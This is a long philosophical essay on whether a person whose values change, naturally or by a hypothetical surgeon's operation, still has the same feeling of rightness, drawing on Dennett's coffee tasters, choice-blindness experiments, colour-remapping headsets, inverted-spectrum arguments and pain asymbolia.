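In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq argues that people who care too little about the suffering of others lack what Bertrand Russell called *knowledge by acquaintance*. This is direct awareness of something, such as the awareness a person with a headache has of the pain. Someone who has never had a headache couldn't get this knowledge from a medical textbook. Atiq takes suffering to include both pain and a felt aversion to it. He argues that if we were acquainted with another person's suffering, we would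 necessarily be motivated to relieve it.

Atiq accepts that nobody can be acquainted with another person's suffering in this way. He thinks empathy is the nearest we can get, because distress on someone else's behalf is itself unpleasant. But empathy doesn't always lead people to help. A man who hears his neighbour sobbing through the wall can relieve his own distress by turning up the radio. Atiq says a person who helps instead shows a kind of intellectual courage, which he compares to being immune to wishful thinking.

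This comparison is partly persuasive, because the man with the radio does seem to be avoiding something he would rather not know. But another man might be just as distressed and knock on her door. The obvious difference is that the second man wants to help her, which looks like a difference in motive rather than knowledge.

A bolder argument is meant to show that a sadist can't fully understand what he enjoys. Philosophers sometimes imagine a version of the emperor Caligula who knows exactly how his victims feel and delights in it. According to this argument, he could fully understand a victim's suffering only by feeling something like it himself, as people do when they vividly remember a bereavement. But if he enjoyed this feeling, it would become less unpleasant and would no longer match what his victim felt. So as long as he fully understood her suffering, he could only be against it.

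Even if this works, Caligula could still understand his victim's agony at noon and gloat about it at one o'clock, when he remembered it well enough to choose his next torture. A defender can reply that by one o'clock Caligula no longer fully understands the agony, because he no longer has anything like it in mind. But decent people rarely meet this standard either. Ruth, for example, can care about the cleaners' wages without feeling their backache.

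If either argument succeeds, learning is harder to distinguish from a change of motive, and the surgeon's task is harder too. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky mentions that some people struggle to see how a being that wanted only paperclips could understand your pain and not care. If Atiq is right, such a being would lack some knowledge. The surgeon would have to keep his patient from ever coming close to that knowledge, or other people's pain would keep distracting her from making paperclips.

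But nobody thinks that a person who understood paperclips well enough would want more of them. She could learn everything about them and still be indifferent. So whatever we conclude about suffering, the patient's new motive can't come from understanding paperclips better.

These arguments also partly support the commenter's claim about feeling. If empathy reproduces something like what other people feel, it presumably draws on pains and aversions we have had ourselves. Someone who starts to care about refugees may imagine their fear by remembering her own. She would then be using a familiar feeling to understand people she used to ignore.

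### The reformed racist

The most detailed defence of Yudkowsky's claim included the prediction that wanting paperclips wouldn't match the patient's memories of her old motives. One commenter replied that it might be easier to make her remember having misunderstood morality, "like a reformed racist" who used to prefer options that harmed minorities. The commenter has experienced a milder version of this. After gaining some insight into ethics, they find their earlier decisions incomprehensible unless they deliberately keep in mind how they used to think.

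Suppose Frank once signed a petition to keep black families off his street because he thought they would bring crime. Thirty years later, he has black neighbours he likes, and he is ashamed of having signed. He thinks his old opinion was wrong, not just a taste he no longer has. The surgeon's patient could see her past the same way. She might be ashamed of having given money to famine relief when she could have bought wire, and her shame might feel very much like Frank's.

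But Frank can say what his mistake was. He believed something false about his neighbours, and even at the time he thought it was wrong to punish people for crimes they hadn't committed. The patient can't point to a mistake like that, because nothing she used to believe supports making paperclips. The surgeon could give her one to point to by making her believe that paperclips suffer, but then she might only be acting on her old concern for suffering.

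Some racists reform without correcting a false belief. Frank might have known all along that the families were harmless and not cared what happened to them. Then he lived next door to one of them for years, borrowed their ladder and went to their daughter's wedding, and found that he did care. He learned a lot about them in that time, but he also got used to them. It is hard to say how much of his change was a response to reasons.

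We may call Frank's change learning partly because we approve of it. Another man might spend years among racists, come to share their views, and say that his eyes had been opened too. He might look back on his old friendships with the same shame Frank feels about the petition. There are good reasons to think Frank is right and the other man is wrong, but those reasons don't depend on any difference in how their shame feels.

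Another commenter points out that fully reprogramming someone would also mean clearing their "moral cache", the old conclusions that people repeat without working them out again. Ordinary reform often leaves some of these in place. Frank's judgement has changed, but he may still tense up from an old fear when a young black man walks towards him at night, although he would be embarrassed to admit it.

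### Learning and reprogramming compared

The table compares Ruth with two versions of the surgeon's patient. In one, the surgeon only connects the patient's existing feeling of rightness to paperclips. In the other, he replaces the parts of her brain that evaluate things.

| | Ruth learns about the wages | The surgeon changes the triggers | The surgeon replaces the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | Still guides her and supports her new opinion | She may remember it, but it no longer guides her | She may remember it, but the parts that applied it are gone |
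| Cause of the change | A fact that gives her a reason | An operation | An operation |
| View of her past self | Ignorant, by a standard she already held | Mistaken, by a standard she didn't hold | Bad at producing paperclips |
| Feeling | Probably the same, with a new object | Probably the same, with a new object | Possibly quite different |

Few real changes are as clear as Ruth's. Murdoch's mother-in-law keeps most of her standards, and Bartky's feminist may keep some and give up others. Fred may have given up the principle he once judged slavery by. The more a person's standards change, the less she can explain her new opinion by what she already believed, and in that way she becomes more like the surgeon's patient.

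We can test whether Ruth's anger depends on a reason by taking the reason away. If her niece rings to say that she misread her contract and the hotel does pay for eight hours, Ruth should calm down. No similar correction would make the patient lose interest in paperclips, because her desire for them doesn't depend on anything else she believes about them. But some of Ruth's values may be equally basic. If someone asked her why it matters that people suffer, she might have nothing to add. She may not have reasoned her way to that concern, and it may have come from her genes and upbringing.

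These differences affect whether a person's new values are justified, but they don't directly show that the values feel different. Helen and her brother can feel the same disgust even though only hers began with a reason. A feeling of rightness could likewise be the same whether a good argument or a surgeon had attached it to a new object.

Having a reason might still affect the rest of the experience. Ruth understands why she is angry, and her anger fits with her other beliefs. The patient might feel that throwing away a paperclip was terribly wrong and have no idea why. Her conviction could then seem alien to her, as a fear of spiders does to someone who knows they are harmless. The two women's experiences would differ, though the feeling of wrongness might be the same in both. The difference might fade once the patient had lived with her conviction for some years and built other beliefs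 around it.

So the commenter's comparison fits the implant, which gives an existing feeling a new trigger. Learning about an injustice often seems to do the same, even when it changes a person's experience as a whole. The comparison doesn't help with the surgeon's more radical operation, because Ruth judges the hotel with the same brain she used to judge her old employer, even after hearing about her niece's wages.

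## Could the changed person tell whether the feeling had changed?

Ruth thinks her anger about the hotel is the same anger she felt twenty years ago over her holiday pay. To know this, she would have to compare the two feelings, but she has only a memory of the earlier one. People often make such comparisons confidently. A woman who goes back to the seaside town of her childhood may say that the chips taste exactly as they used to, though she can only compare them with her memory of the old ones.

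### Two coffee tasters

In *Quining Qualia*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988) imagines two Maxwell House coffee tasters, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn, whose job is to make sure the coffee tastes the same year after year. When they joined about six years ago, both thought it was the best coffee there was, but now neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with some other part of him that analyses tastes, and that he would still love the coffee if it tasted to him as it used to.

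Either man could be wrong. The taste might have changed so gradually for Chase that he didn't notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards might have shifted without his knowing, so that he misremembers how the coffee used to taste. Dennett compares this to returning to a childhood classroom and finding the desk much smaller than remembered. Both the taste and the standards might also have changed a little in each man.

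Neither can find out by paying closer attention to his coffee. He can only compare how it tastes today with how he remembers it tasting, and if the two differ, his memory may be wrong. The walker in Siegel's forest has the same problem when she says that the pines look different now that she can recognise them.

Dennett makes a similar point about colour. Suppose you wake up and the grass seems to have turned red. A surgeon might have swapped some of the signals in your optic nerves overnight, so that grass now gives you a new colour experience. Or he might have left your vision alone and altered the links in your brain that let you compare today's colours with those you remember. In that case grass looks as it always has, but you are convinced that it used to look different. You would be equally astonished after either operation, and you could not tell from your experience which one you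 had had.

### What could other people find out?

Dennett thinks that other people could learn more about the tasters than the tasters can by introspection. They could give Chase unlabelled coffees, teas and wines, and ask him to identify the same drinks again a few minutes later. If he can't recognise a drink after a few minutes, we have little reason to trust his memory of one from six years ago. If he does well and also knows a lot about styles of coffee, his claim to have become more sophisticated is more believable. If physiologists found a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds to his judgements, that would support his story.

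Such tests are most useful in extreme cases. What Chase says and does about the coffee depends on both how it tastes to him and how he reacts to the taste, so a test of his behaviour measures only the combined result. If the taste has shifted slightly and his standards have shifted a little less than he thinks, the tests may not detect these changes.

Knowing more about his brain might not help either. Suppose a surgeon swaps the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him. He eventually adapts and talks and eats like everyone else again. Physiologists discover that he adapted because his brain changed how it uses memories to compare tastes. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, but he now remembers it as always tasting that way. Or perhaps his brain makes the comparison before he consciously tastes anything, and sugar tastes sweet to him again. Dennett argues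 that the physiological facts fit both stories, because they don't show at which stage the conscious taste appears.

### Does it follow that there are no qualia?

Chase tells his wife that the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes it. She tells him not to be silly, because she thinks adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might agree, saying he would never have kept drinking beer if it still tasted the way his first sip did.

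Dennett loathes cauliflower. He imagines someone offering him a pill that will make him like it without changing its taste at all, and he suspects that this offer contradicts itself. If the pill worked, he would admit that cauliflower tasted more or less the same, since it wouldn't have started to taste like chocolate cake. But he would resist saying that it tasted the way it used to.

So Chase has to decide whether to count his dislike as part of the taste. If he counts it, the taste depends partly on how he reacts, so it isn't *intrinsic*, or independent of everything else. If he leaves it out, he can't tell whether the taste has changed, so it doesn't seem to be something he knows directly. Philosophers traditionally took qualia to be both intrinsic and directly known, as well as private and impossible to put into words. Alter, Howell and Kind's *Coffee Tasters* presents the story as casting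 doubt on whether this idea is coherent. Dennett thinks nothing fits the traditional description and concludes that "there simply are no qualia at all". He accepts that conscious experiences have properties and denies only that any of them are special in the traditional ways.

A defender of qualia can accept everything Dennett says about memory. Dennett knew of no one at the time who thought that Chase and Sanborn couldn't be mistaken. The defender can say that a person is directly aware of how her coffee tastes now without being an authority on how it tasted six years ago. Dennett asks why anyone would claim to know how it tastes now if nothing follows from that about Chase or Sanborn. But a man with toothache knows that it hurts even if he can't say whether last winter's toothache was the same.

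The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a milder definition of qualia as whatever features make experiences feel alike or different. This doesn't imply that a person can always tell when two of her experiences are alike. Dennett replies that it is unclear which features count. Some of his visual experiences are alike in making him think about going to bed, and he can notice this by introspection, but it isn't obvious whether this similarity is part of how they feel.

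Defenders may also insist that there is a right answer about whether the taste has changed for Chase, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett compares this to a question about people who wear spectacles that turn everything upside down. After several days they adapt very well. He thinks it would be naive to insist that either the scene has turned the right way up again for them, or it is still upside down and the rest of the mind has adjusted. That question may indeed have no answer. But whether things look upside down seems closely tied to how people reach and walk, and the taste of coffee doesn't seem tied to action in that way, so Chase's question might have an answer even if the one about the spectacles doesn't.

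Someone who uses "quale" only for a particular felt quality can therefore accept much of Dennett's argument and still ask whether a feeling has changed, though she should be less confident of her own answer.

### From coffee to rightness

When someone's values change, a thing she never cared about can start to feel right. Suppose a surgeon changes the values of two women, Joan and Dora, with the same operation. Joan says that making paperclips now feels right in just the way that being honest used to. Dora says that the feeling is unlike any she has had before. The operation may have had the same effect on both of them, and they may differ only in how they remember or describe their old feelings.

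Joan can't easily take the tests that Chase could. He can still drink the coffee, but if honesty no longer moves her, returning a lost purse won't bring back her old feeling. The convert is better placed, because she still repays her debts. She might pay a friend back on Tuesday and keep the sabbath on Saturday, and compare the two feelings after a few days instead of many years. But if her conversion also changed how repaying a debt feels, she would be comparing two new feelings, which could be exactly alike even if neither resembled the old one.

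There are several ways in which a person might fail to discover what had happened to her:

- **She doesn't notice that her values have changed.** A man who admired strikers at twenty and thinks them selfish at sixty may believe that he has always thought so.
- **She misremembers the old feeling.** She knows that she used to value something else, but she remembers valuing it as duller or more intense than it was.
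- **She can't compare the feelings.** She remembers the old feeling about as well as anyone could, but she can't say whether it was the same as the new one, just as someone may know two wines well and be unsure whether they are sour in the same way.

Joan would almost certainly notice that her values had changed, because her friends would mention it and she would see that she was now collecting paperclips. But her friends couldn't tell her what caring about honesty had felt like to her.

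### Opinions reversed without warning

Psychologists have studied how readily people overlook a change in their own choices. In the first experiment on this *choice blindness*, participants saw pairs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed at the time. Some participants justified their choice by mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

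*Magic on the Menu* describes a version that resembles Chase's blind tasting. Shoppers in a supermarket tasted two jams or two teas and said which they preferred. The researchers then secretly turned over a double-ended jar, so when the shoppers tasted their "favourite" again and explained their decision, they were tasting the other one. People often failed to notice, although only moments had passed. Chase is a professional, but he is relying on a six-year-old memory.

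Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, played a similar trick with moral opinions. They recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave each twelve statements to rate from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, such as whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

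Participants rated statements on a clipboard. When they folded the first page over the back, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements stuck there, exposing the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a woman who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

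Participants noticed about a third of the reversed principles and almost half of the reversed news issues at the time. Those who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who did not know the participants' original answers agreed unanimously that 53 per cent had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

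People had real opinions on at least some of these matters. Hall and colleagues left out neutral answers, and the reversals people accepted had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of their most extreme answers. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

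Hall and colleagues point out that if people had gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to them. Perhaps reading a statement from a clipboard doesn't produce much feeling. Or perhaps a statement feels right partly because a person thinks it is her own view, and the feeling moved to the new statement when she took it for her own. In that case, her feeling of rightness would have gained a new object within seconds without her noticing. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct, because the researchers didn't measure how the statements felt.

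It also doesn't show that anyone's values changed. The researchers changed an answer sheet, and people can miss an altered answer without changing their minds. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, therefore tested whether people kept the opinions they had accepted. They asked 140 people at Lund University how far they agreed with political proposals, such as having the state take over schools from local councils. A tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected 48 per cent of these changes. They rated the proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

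| What happened to the answer | On the opposite side a few minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet moved it and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| The tablet moved it and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| The tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% |

Half the participants only read out their answers, while the other half also gave reasons for them. When people accepted a false answer, their opinions shifted further if they had argued for it. Strandberg and colleagues replicated these findings with another 232 people. Those with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but those more involved in politics did not. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg reports further studies run close to real elections, in which inventing reasons again seems to have helped change people's opinions.

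The effect doesn't always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people came to prefer faces they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen. But according to Strandberg and colleagues, this preference had disappeared a week later.

These experiments are mainly evidence about whether people notice that their values have changed. They suggest that someone can change sides on a single issue without realising it, although the researchers didn't ask participants in the follow-up whether they thought they had changed their minds. People were also less confident of the answers they let pass than of those they corrected. It would be much harder to take up a new religion, or an interest in paperclips, without noticing.

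### Remembering an old opinion

Other studies look at how people remember their earlier opinions. *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on social issues, including whether bussing children to school would help racial integration, and later tested how well the students remembered those opinions. The article presents the result as evidence that people can change their minds and become convinced that they have always held their new opinion. Wood (1982), in *The Retrieval of Attitude Relevant Information from Memory*, cites a 1970 study that similarly found that people tended to recall their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones, even when they had only recently changed their minds.

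According to self-perception theory, which Wood discusses, people who lack access to their own attitudes infer them from outward cues. Similarly, a man who can't remember what he thought about a strike forty years ago might start from what he thinks now. He might fill in his old feelings this way too, and "remember" being irritated by strikers he had actually admired. But the claim about feelings goes beyond the evidence, because the students recalled their opinions, not how it felt to hold them.

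None of these experiments tests whether people can compare two feelings accurately. The researchers who switched the jam knew it was a different jam, so they could tell when a shopper had made a mistake. To tell whether Joan had made a mistake, they would need to know whether her feeling about paperclips was the same as her old feeling about honesty, and they have no independent way to check.

With practice, she might get better at comparing feelings. Dennett describes plucking the lowest string of a guitar, which many people hear as a single sound. If they then touch the string lightly at its midpoint and pluck it, they hear a higher, purer note. When they pluck the open string again, they can hear that note within the original sound. In the same way, the convert might learn to notice a solemnity in her feeling about the sabbath, and then find it in her feeling about debts too. But she couldn't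 go back and check for it in the feeling she had before her conversion. She might also wonder whether the solemnity had been there all along or had appeared only when she learned to attend to it.

### What would the patient remember?

A commenter on *By Which It May Be Judged* predicted that wanting paperclips wouldn't match the patient's memories of her old motives. The commenter thought the surgeon could prevent the mismatch only by tampering with those memories.

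The patient might report such a difference, but her report would be poor evidence that the feeling of rightness had changed. Suppose the surgeon left that feeling intact and connected it to paperclips instead of honesty. When she remembers returning a purse, she knows that it felt right at the time, but the memory no longer moves her, just as Bob remembers his disgust without feeling disgusted. Making paperclips now feels strongly right to her. She could easily mistake the contrast between having a feeling and not having one for a difference between two feelings.

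If the surgeon replaced the parts of her brain that evaluate things, the new parts might be unable to use her old memories. She might then notice a difference, or she might find that she couldn't recall her old motives well enough to compare them with her new ones. She might also reconstruct her old motives from her present ones, much as people in the memory studies seem to have reconstructed their opinions, and conclude that doing right had always felt like this. So the surgeon might not have to alter her memories to hide the change from her.

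Another commenter asks, "Would you notice if your morals changed when you weren't looking?" One person replies that they probably would, because they habitually compare their present moral intuitions with stored versions of earlier ones. If the stored version is accurate, this comparison could reveal that a person used to think stealing was wrong and now thinks it is fine. The people in the park had their earlier answers in front of them and still didn't notice that someone had altered those answers. Even an accurate record that stealing seemed wrong last year wouldn't preserve how its wrongness felt.

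The commenter who told the story of the captain gives the example of two vampires who both crave blood. One says his craving feels like hunger, and the other says hers feels like lust. The commenter thinks these reports tell us something about how the vampires' experiences differ, and they do seem more informative than hearing only that a feeling is new. But neither vampire still feels the old hunger for food or lust for sex, so they too are comparing a present feeling with a remembered one.

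A vampire who still got hungry for bread could better compare that hunger with the hunger for blood. The surgeon could help his patient in the same way by fitting a switch that made her care about honesty in the morning and paperclips in the afternoon. Mr B. had a similar advantage, because his old taste in music came back whenever his stimulator was off. With practice, the patient might give consistent answers about whether the two feelings were alike. She would still be relying on memory, though only of that morning. Even a memory that recent may be unreliable, since many of the jam shoppers had less time to forget and still didn't notice the swap.

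## How different can the objects of a feeling become before the feeling itself differs?

A man who has always loved plums tries his first fig and finds it delicious. Nobody would say that deliciousness itself now feels different to him. But suppose a surgeon rewires his brain so that the circuits that used to respond to good food now respond to the sight of a bright light and nothing else. A commenter on *By Which It May Be Judged* thinks it plausible that the man's experience would then be at least somewhat different.

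The commenter calls this a *sorites* problem, after the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain still leaves a heap, but if someone keeps removing grains, eventually there is no heap. Similarly, a small change in what a person finds delicious might leave the feeling the same and a very large one might alter it, with no sharp line in between. If so, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a person whose values have changed still has her old feeling. The convert's feeling about the sabbath might be almost the same as her feeling about debts, while the woman who wants paperclips might have a feeling much less like her old one.

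As with Sarah's vowels, the man's experience as a whole would change even if the feeling stayed the same. The commenter needs a reason to think deliciousness itself includes something specific to food.

### Does red feel bloody?

The commenter's reason is that feelings carry associations. Red feels slightly like blood, green feels slightly like forests, and deliciousness feels "more foodish than lightish". According to the commenter, a clone of you who grew up where forests were red and blood was green would experience green partly as you do, but with a faint overtone of blood, even when he looked at a plain green card. The commenter suggests that the feeling of virtue similarly depends in part on which things we think of as virtuous.

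Another comment makes the same point about birds. If the smallest birds were ten feet tall, the thought of a bird would presumably feel different, because it would no longer faintly remind us of robins.

An opponent replies that red can evoke blood without feeling bloody. The smell of chlorine may remind a woman of her school swimming lessons, but that doesn't make it a school-like smell. Dark green makes it easier for the opponent to think of leaves, but the opponent can't find anything "naturey" in the green itself. If oceans and forests swapped colours, the same green would bring waves to mind and, the opponent thinks, look just as it does now. The opponent finds it odd to suppose that new triggers would give a feeling a new flavour, which would be a bit like synaesthesia, in which people see colours when they hear sounds.

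The opponent and the defender agree more than they seem to. The opponent accepts that seeing green and thinking of waves is, as a whole, a different experience from seeing green and thinking of leaves. The defender admits that evoking blood and feeling bloody are hard to separate in practice, and isn't sure that experience divides into smallest parts. But they do disagree about the plain green card. To settle that, we would want to change what a colour reminds people of and then see whether the colour itself had changed.

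In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, Grush, Jaswal and colleagues (2015) came close to doing this. They built a headset with a camera and goggles that shifted every colour, so that tomatoes looked blue, broccoli red and the sky green. One researcher, RG, wore it for several hours a day for a week. Another, JK, wore it for six days, taking it off only to sleep in a blindfold and to shower in the dark with his eyes closed.

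The colours never went back to normal for either of them. Stop signs still looked blue at the end. But JK's expectations changed. Twice, late in the six days, everything suddenly seemed normal, and he panicked because he thought the equipment had failed. Then he saw that his hand was purple, which meant the equipment was still working, and he calmed down. He said that a "this is weird" signal had stopped.

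When most people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they usually stop when it is very slightly blue, because they expect yellow. The researchers also tested JK for this effect. He showed it before the experiment, for bananas and most of the other things tested, but it had almost disappeared by the end. He seems to have been losing his old associations between objects and colours, and perhaps gaining new ones.

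At first both men found every dish in a set of photographs unappealing, and JK lost his appetite in front of a glossy red salad. By the end, the dishes they had originally liked best had regained about half of their lost appeal. So the appeal of a food's colour seems to adapt faster than the perception of the colour.

This favours the opponent, since JK's associations shifted while blue still looked blue. But the defender claims only that the overtones are slight and that they come from a lifetime of seeing forests and blood. Six days may be too short to change them, and nobody asked JK whether blue had taken on a faint overtone of stop signs. Grush and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the only two subjects were also investigators. A larger study might not help much if it were brief. In *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality* (Konakanchi,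 Bosten and colleagues, 2025), people spent four hours in a similar headset. Afterwards, the shades they picked out as pure yellow and pure blue had not changed. These participants, too, disliked the look of oddly coloured food.

If the defender is right about overtones, the operation itself would change very little about the feeling of rightness in the woman who wants paperclips. She spent thirty years feeling that it was right to comfort friends and return lost purses, so the feeling would have overtones of grateful faces. If the surgeon only connected it to paperclips, those overtones would presumably still be there the next morning, and filling a box with paperclips might feel faintly like cheering someone up. The feeling could change more over the years, as she came to associate it with wire and cardboard.

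### One craving, two feelings

One of the two vampires craves blood as if hungry, and the other as if in lust. They want the same thing, but their cravings feel different, so the object of a craving can't be all that determines how it feels.

The example also gives a reason to expect an old feeling to survive a large change of object. Blood is not much like bread, and even less like a lover. If the first vampire's craving is hunger, it has survived the change because the same bodily system produces it. A pure representationalist can reply that the vampires represent blood differently, one as something to eat and the other as something sexually exciting. That seems reasonable, but it also makes the object less important, because the two contents differ in how they present the blood.

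The commenter who imagined the vampires also points out that "feels like" is ambiguous. A man with flu who says he feels as if a bear had mauled him means that his aches bring a mauling to mind, though he has never been mauled. When the first vampire says that his craving feels like hunger, he might mean only that it reminds him of hunger, in which case it could be a new feeling, or that it *is* hunger, now directed at blood. Someone who says that making paperclips feels like doing right could likewise mean either.

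### The inverted spectrum

If the same object can be accompanied by different feelings, perhaps two people could have different feelings about everything without anyone finding out. Philosophers have discussed this possibility for colour since the seventeenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* quotes John Locke, who imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the appearance that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, because each learned the words by looking at flowers. They would also sort flowers equally well, so they would never discover the difference.

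A common argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. A person's colours could swap overnight. She would wake up and say that the sky looked red and that glowing coals looked blue.
2. She could then relearn her colour words, so that she called the coals "red" again, while remembering that they used to look different.
3. She could forget how they used to look. She would now talk and act just like everyone else.
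4. If so, someone could be born that way.

JK went partway through the second step, since he got used to his purple hand but could still tell it was purple. The third step is the most doubtful, because her colours may have gone back to normal, just as sugar may have started to taste sweet again to Dennett's coffee taster.

Human colours also aren't symmetrical enough to swap without anyone noticing. The most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue. Dark yellow looks brown, while dark blue still looks blue. If Locke's second man had blue and yellow exchanged, he would say that the most vivid "blue" was lighter than the most vivid "yellow", and people would wonder why. Some philosophers respond by imagining creatures who see only shades of grey, or whose colours are arranged more symmetrically than ours. Others argue that no range of colours could be perfectly symmetrical.

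Smaller differences do exist. In one study of 50 people, the wavelength of light that looked purely green, with no hint of blue or yellow, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. So two people with normal sight may see slightly different greens when they look at the same leaf, even though they call nearly all the same things green. Their moral feelings might differ just as slightly. Two sisters who share all their values could both feel that cruelty is wrong, one slightly more strongly than the other, and attribute the difference to temperament if they noticed it at all.

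### Inverted Earth

In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) gives an argument he considers better because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or inner life changing. He describes a planet like ours except that everything has the opposite colour, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are swapped too, so they call the sky "blue". Scientists fit you with colour-reversing lenses and take you there. The two reversals cancel out, so the sky looks to you just as it did at home.

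At first you are mistaken, since you take a yellow sky to be blue. But Block thinks that after fifty years among the locals, your thoughts and experiences will be about the colours that are really there. He borrows a comparison in which someone who can recognise Margaret Thatcher moves to a planet where she has a double. At first the newcomer mistakes the double for Thatcher, but eventually the newcomer's "that's Thatcher" refers to the double and is true. If Block is correct about colour, your experience of the sky now represents yellow, though it feels just as it did when it represented blue. What an experience represents would then not determine how it feels.

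Representationalists can deny that the content changes, for example by saying that content depends on the conditions in which human vision evolved. Michael Tye and William Lycan, both representationalists, deny that Block's case defeats their kind of theory. In *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, Bartlett says he thinks people in the debate have been confused about who has to prove what. He concludes that the causal theory of content, which Block attacks, has more serious problems than even its critics suppose.

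We can try to build the same case for values. Vera warms to people who comfort each other and recoils from people who hurt each other. Scientists give her a headset that makes every slap look and sound like a hug, and every hug like a slap. Then they take her to a planet where people slap each other exactly when we would hug. At the railway station, a father slaps his daughter. Vera sees a hug and feels the warmth she would have felt at home.

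After fifty years, slaps have made her feel warmth for most of her life. Her brain is no different from how it would have been on Earth, so it is hard to believe that the warmth feels different. But anyone who thinks that the causes of a feeling determine its content, and that its content determines how it feels, has to say that the warmth does feel different. The parallel works as well as the original in this respect.

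But Vera's values haven't changed. She still approves of hugging, not slapping. She has been watching slaps without knowing it, and would be horrified if she took off the headset. Colour is different, because once the colour words of Block's traveller have changed their meaning, none of her other beliefs about the sky turns out to be false.

To change Vera's values, the scientists would have to make the swap further in, after she had recognised what the father was doing. She would then see a slap as a slap and warm to it. This is close to what the surgeon did to Ana, who now likes the thought of leaving her neighbour on his doorstep. Ana's feeling is now about something else, which we can't say of Vera's after the outer swap. But Ana's brain has changed, so although her feeling is probably the same, we can't be as sure of that as we can with Vera.

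### Could pain feel good?

So far, the pleasant feeling has stayed pleasant and only its object has changed. A more radical inversion would swap the feelings themselves. Imagine that when Otto burns his hand, he feels what other people feel in a warm bath, and when he takes a warm bath, he feels what they feel when they burn themselves. Like Locke's second man, he behaves normally. He snatches his hand from the stove, swears, and takes a long bath every evening.

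Otto is much harder to imagine than someone who sees yellow where we see blue and calls it "blue". We can picture that person because how blue looks doesn't make us approach or avoid it. If Otto's burn feels wonderful, a reflex could explain why he pulls his hand away, but not why he dreads the next burn or buys oven gloves. Being repelled seems to be part of how pain feels. If it is, nobody could feel pain and be drawn to it the way people are drawn to a warm bath.

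The lack of contradiction in Otto's story is weak evidence that he is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing colour, many philosophers think a coherent description can describe something impossible. For example, nobody can tell that gold has the atomic number 79 just by thinking, yet on the usual view it could not have had any other.

A partial inversion, in which a sensation keeps its quality but changes its valence, is easier to accept. People who love very hot curries seem to feel the burning and enjoy it, though perhaps they enjoy the flavour and put up with the burning. If the quality can occur without the unpleasantness, a surgeon could make Otto's burn pleasant while it still felt hot and sharp. Otto would then no longer snatch his hand away.

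### Pain that doesn't bother people

The best evidence that people can perceive the object of a feeling without having the usual feeling is pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, Schilder and Stengel described a patient in 1928 who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over their body but didn't recognise anything unpleasant in a painful stimulus, and who also injured themselves. Doctors have reported about 30 cases since the condition was first described. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues presented six more patients, who could feel and identify pain but reacted to it far less than most people do.

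The philosopher Nikola Grahek made the condition famous in his field. Duval and Klein (2025) quote his view that it is the only straightforward case "in which severe pain is not experienced as unpleasant at all". On this interpretation, the patients keep the sensory part of pain but lose the part that hurts. The sensation that remains would then lack the repelling quality of ordinary pain.

Klein disagrees in *What pain asymbolia really shows*. He thinks that the patients have lost a general ability to care about what happens to their bodies, so their indifference is evidence about how they relate to their pain, not about what pain is. Bain (2014) reports in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that the patients are also indifferent to visual and verbal threats, which supports Klein's view. A patient who ignores a raised fist hasn't been hit yet, so his indifference can't be due to a sensation losing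 its unpleasantness. Bain accepts this part of Klein's account but thinks that the patients' abnormality makes their pains abnormal too.

*Pain suffering and the self* quotes Klein's suggestion that pain in this condition feels like a sensation that the patients can no longer identify with "as their own". He compares this with *depersonalisation*, in which people feel detached from their own experiences. Emotions can be affected too. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* quotes a patient who said that he felt anger only "from the outside", by its effects on his body.

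Other philosophers doubt that asymbolia is a kind of pain. In *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (2023), Griffith and Kind argue that the clinical evidence doesn't support the usual interpretation and that its defenders contradict themselves. Duval and Klein reply in *Pain asymbolia is probably still pain* that these criticisms are fairly weak. But they also think that nobody can settle the dispute without deciding whether asymbolia, as a neurological condition, is the loss of one specific ability or part of a wider disorder. In *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?* (2023), Klein and Duval trace a similar disagreement to older German and French medical traditions.

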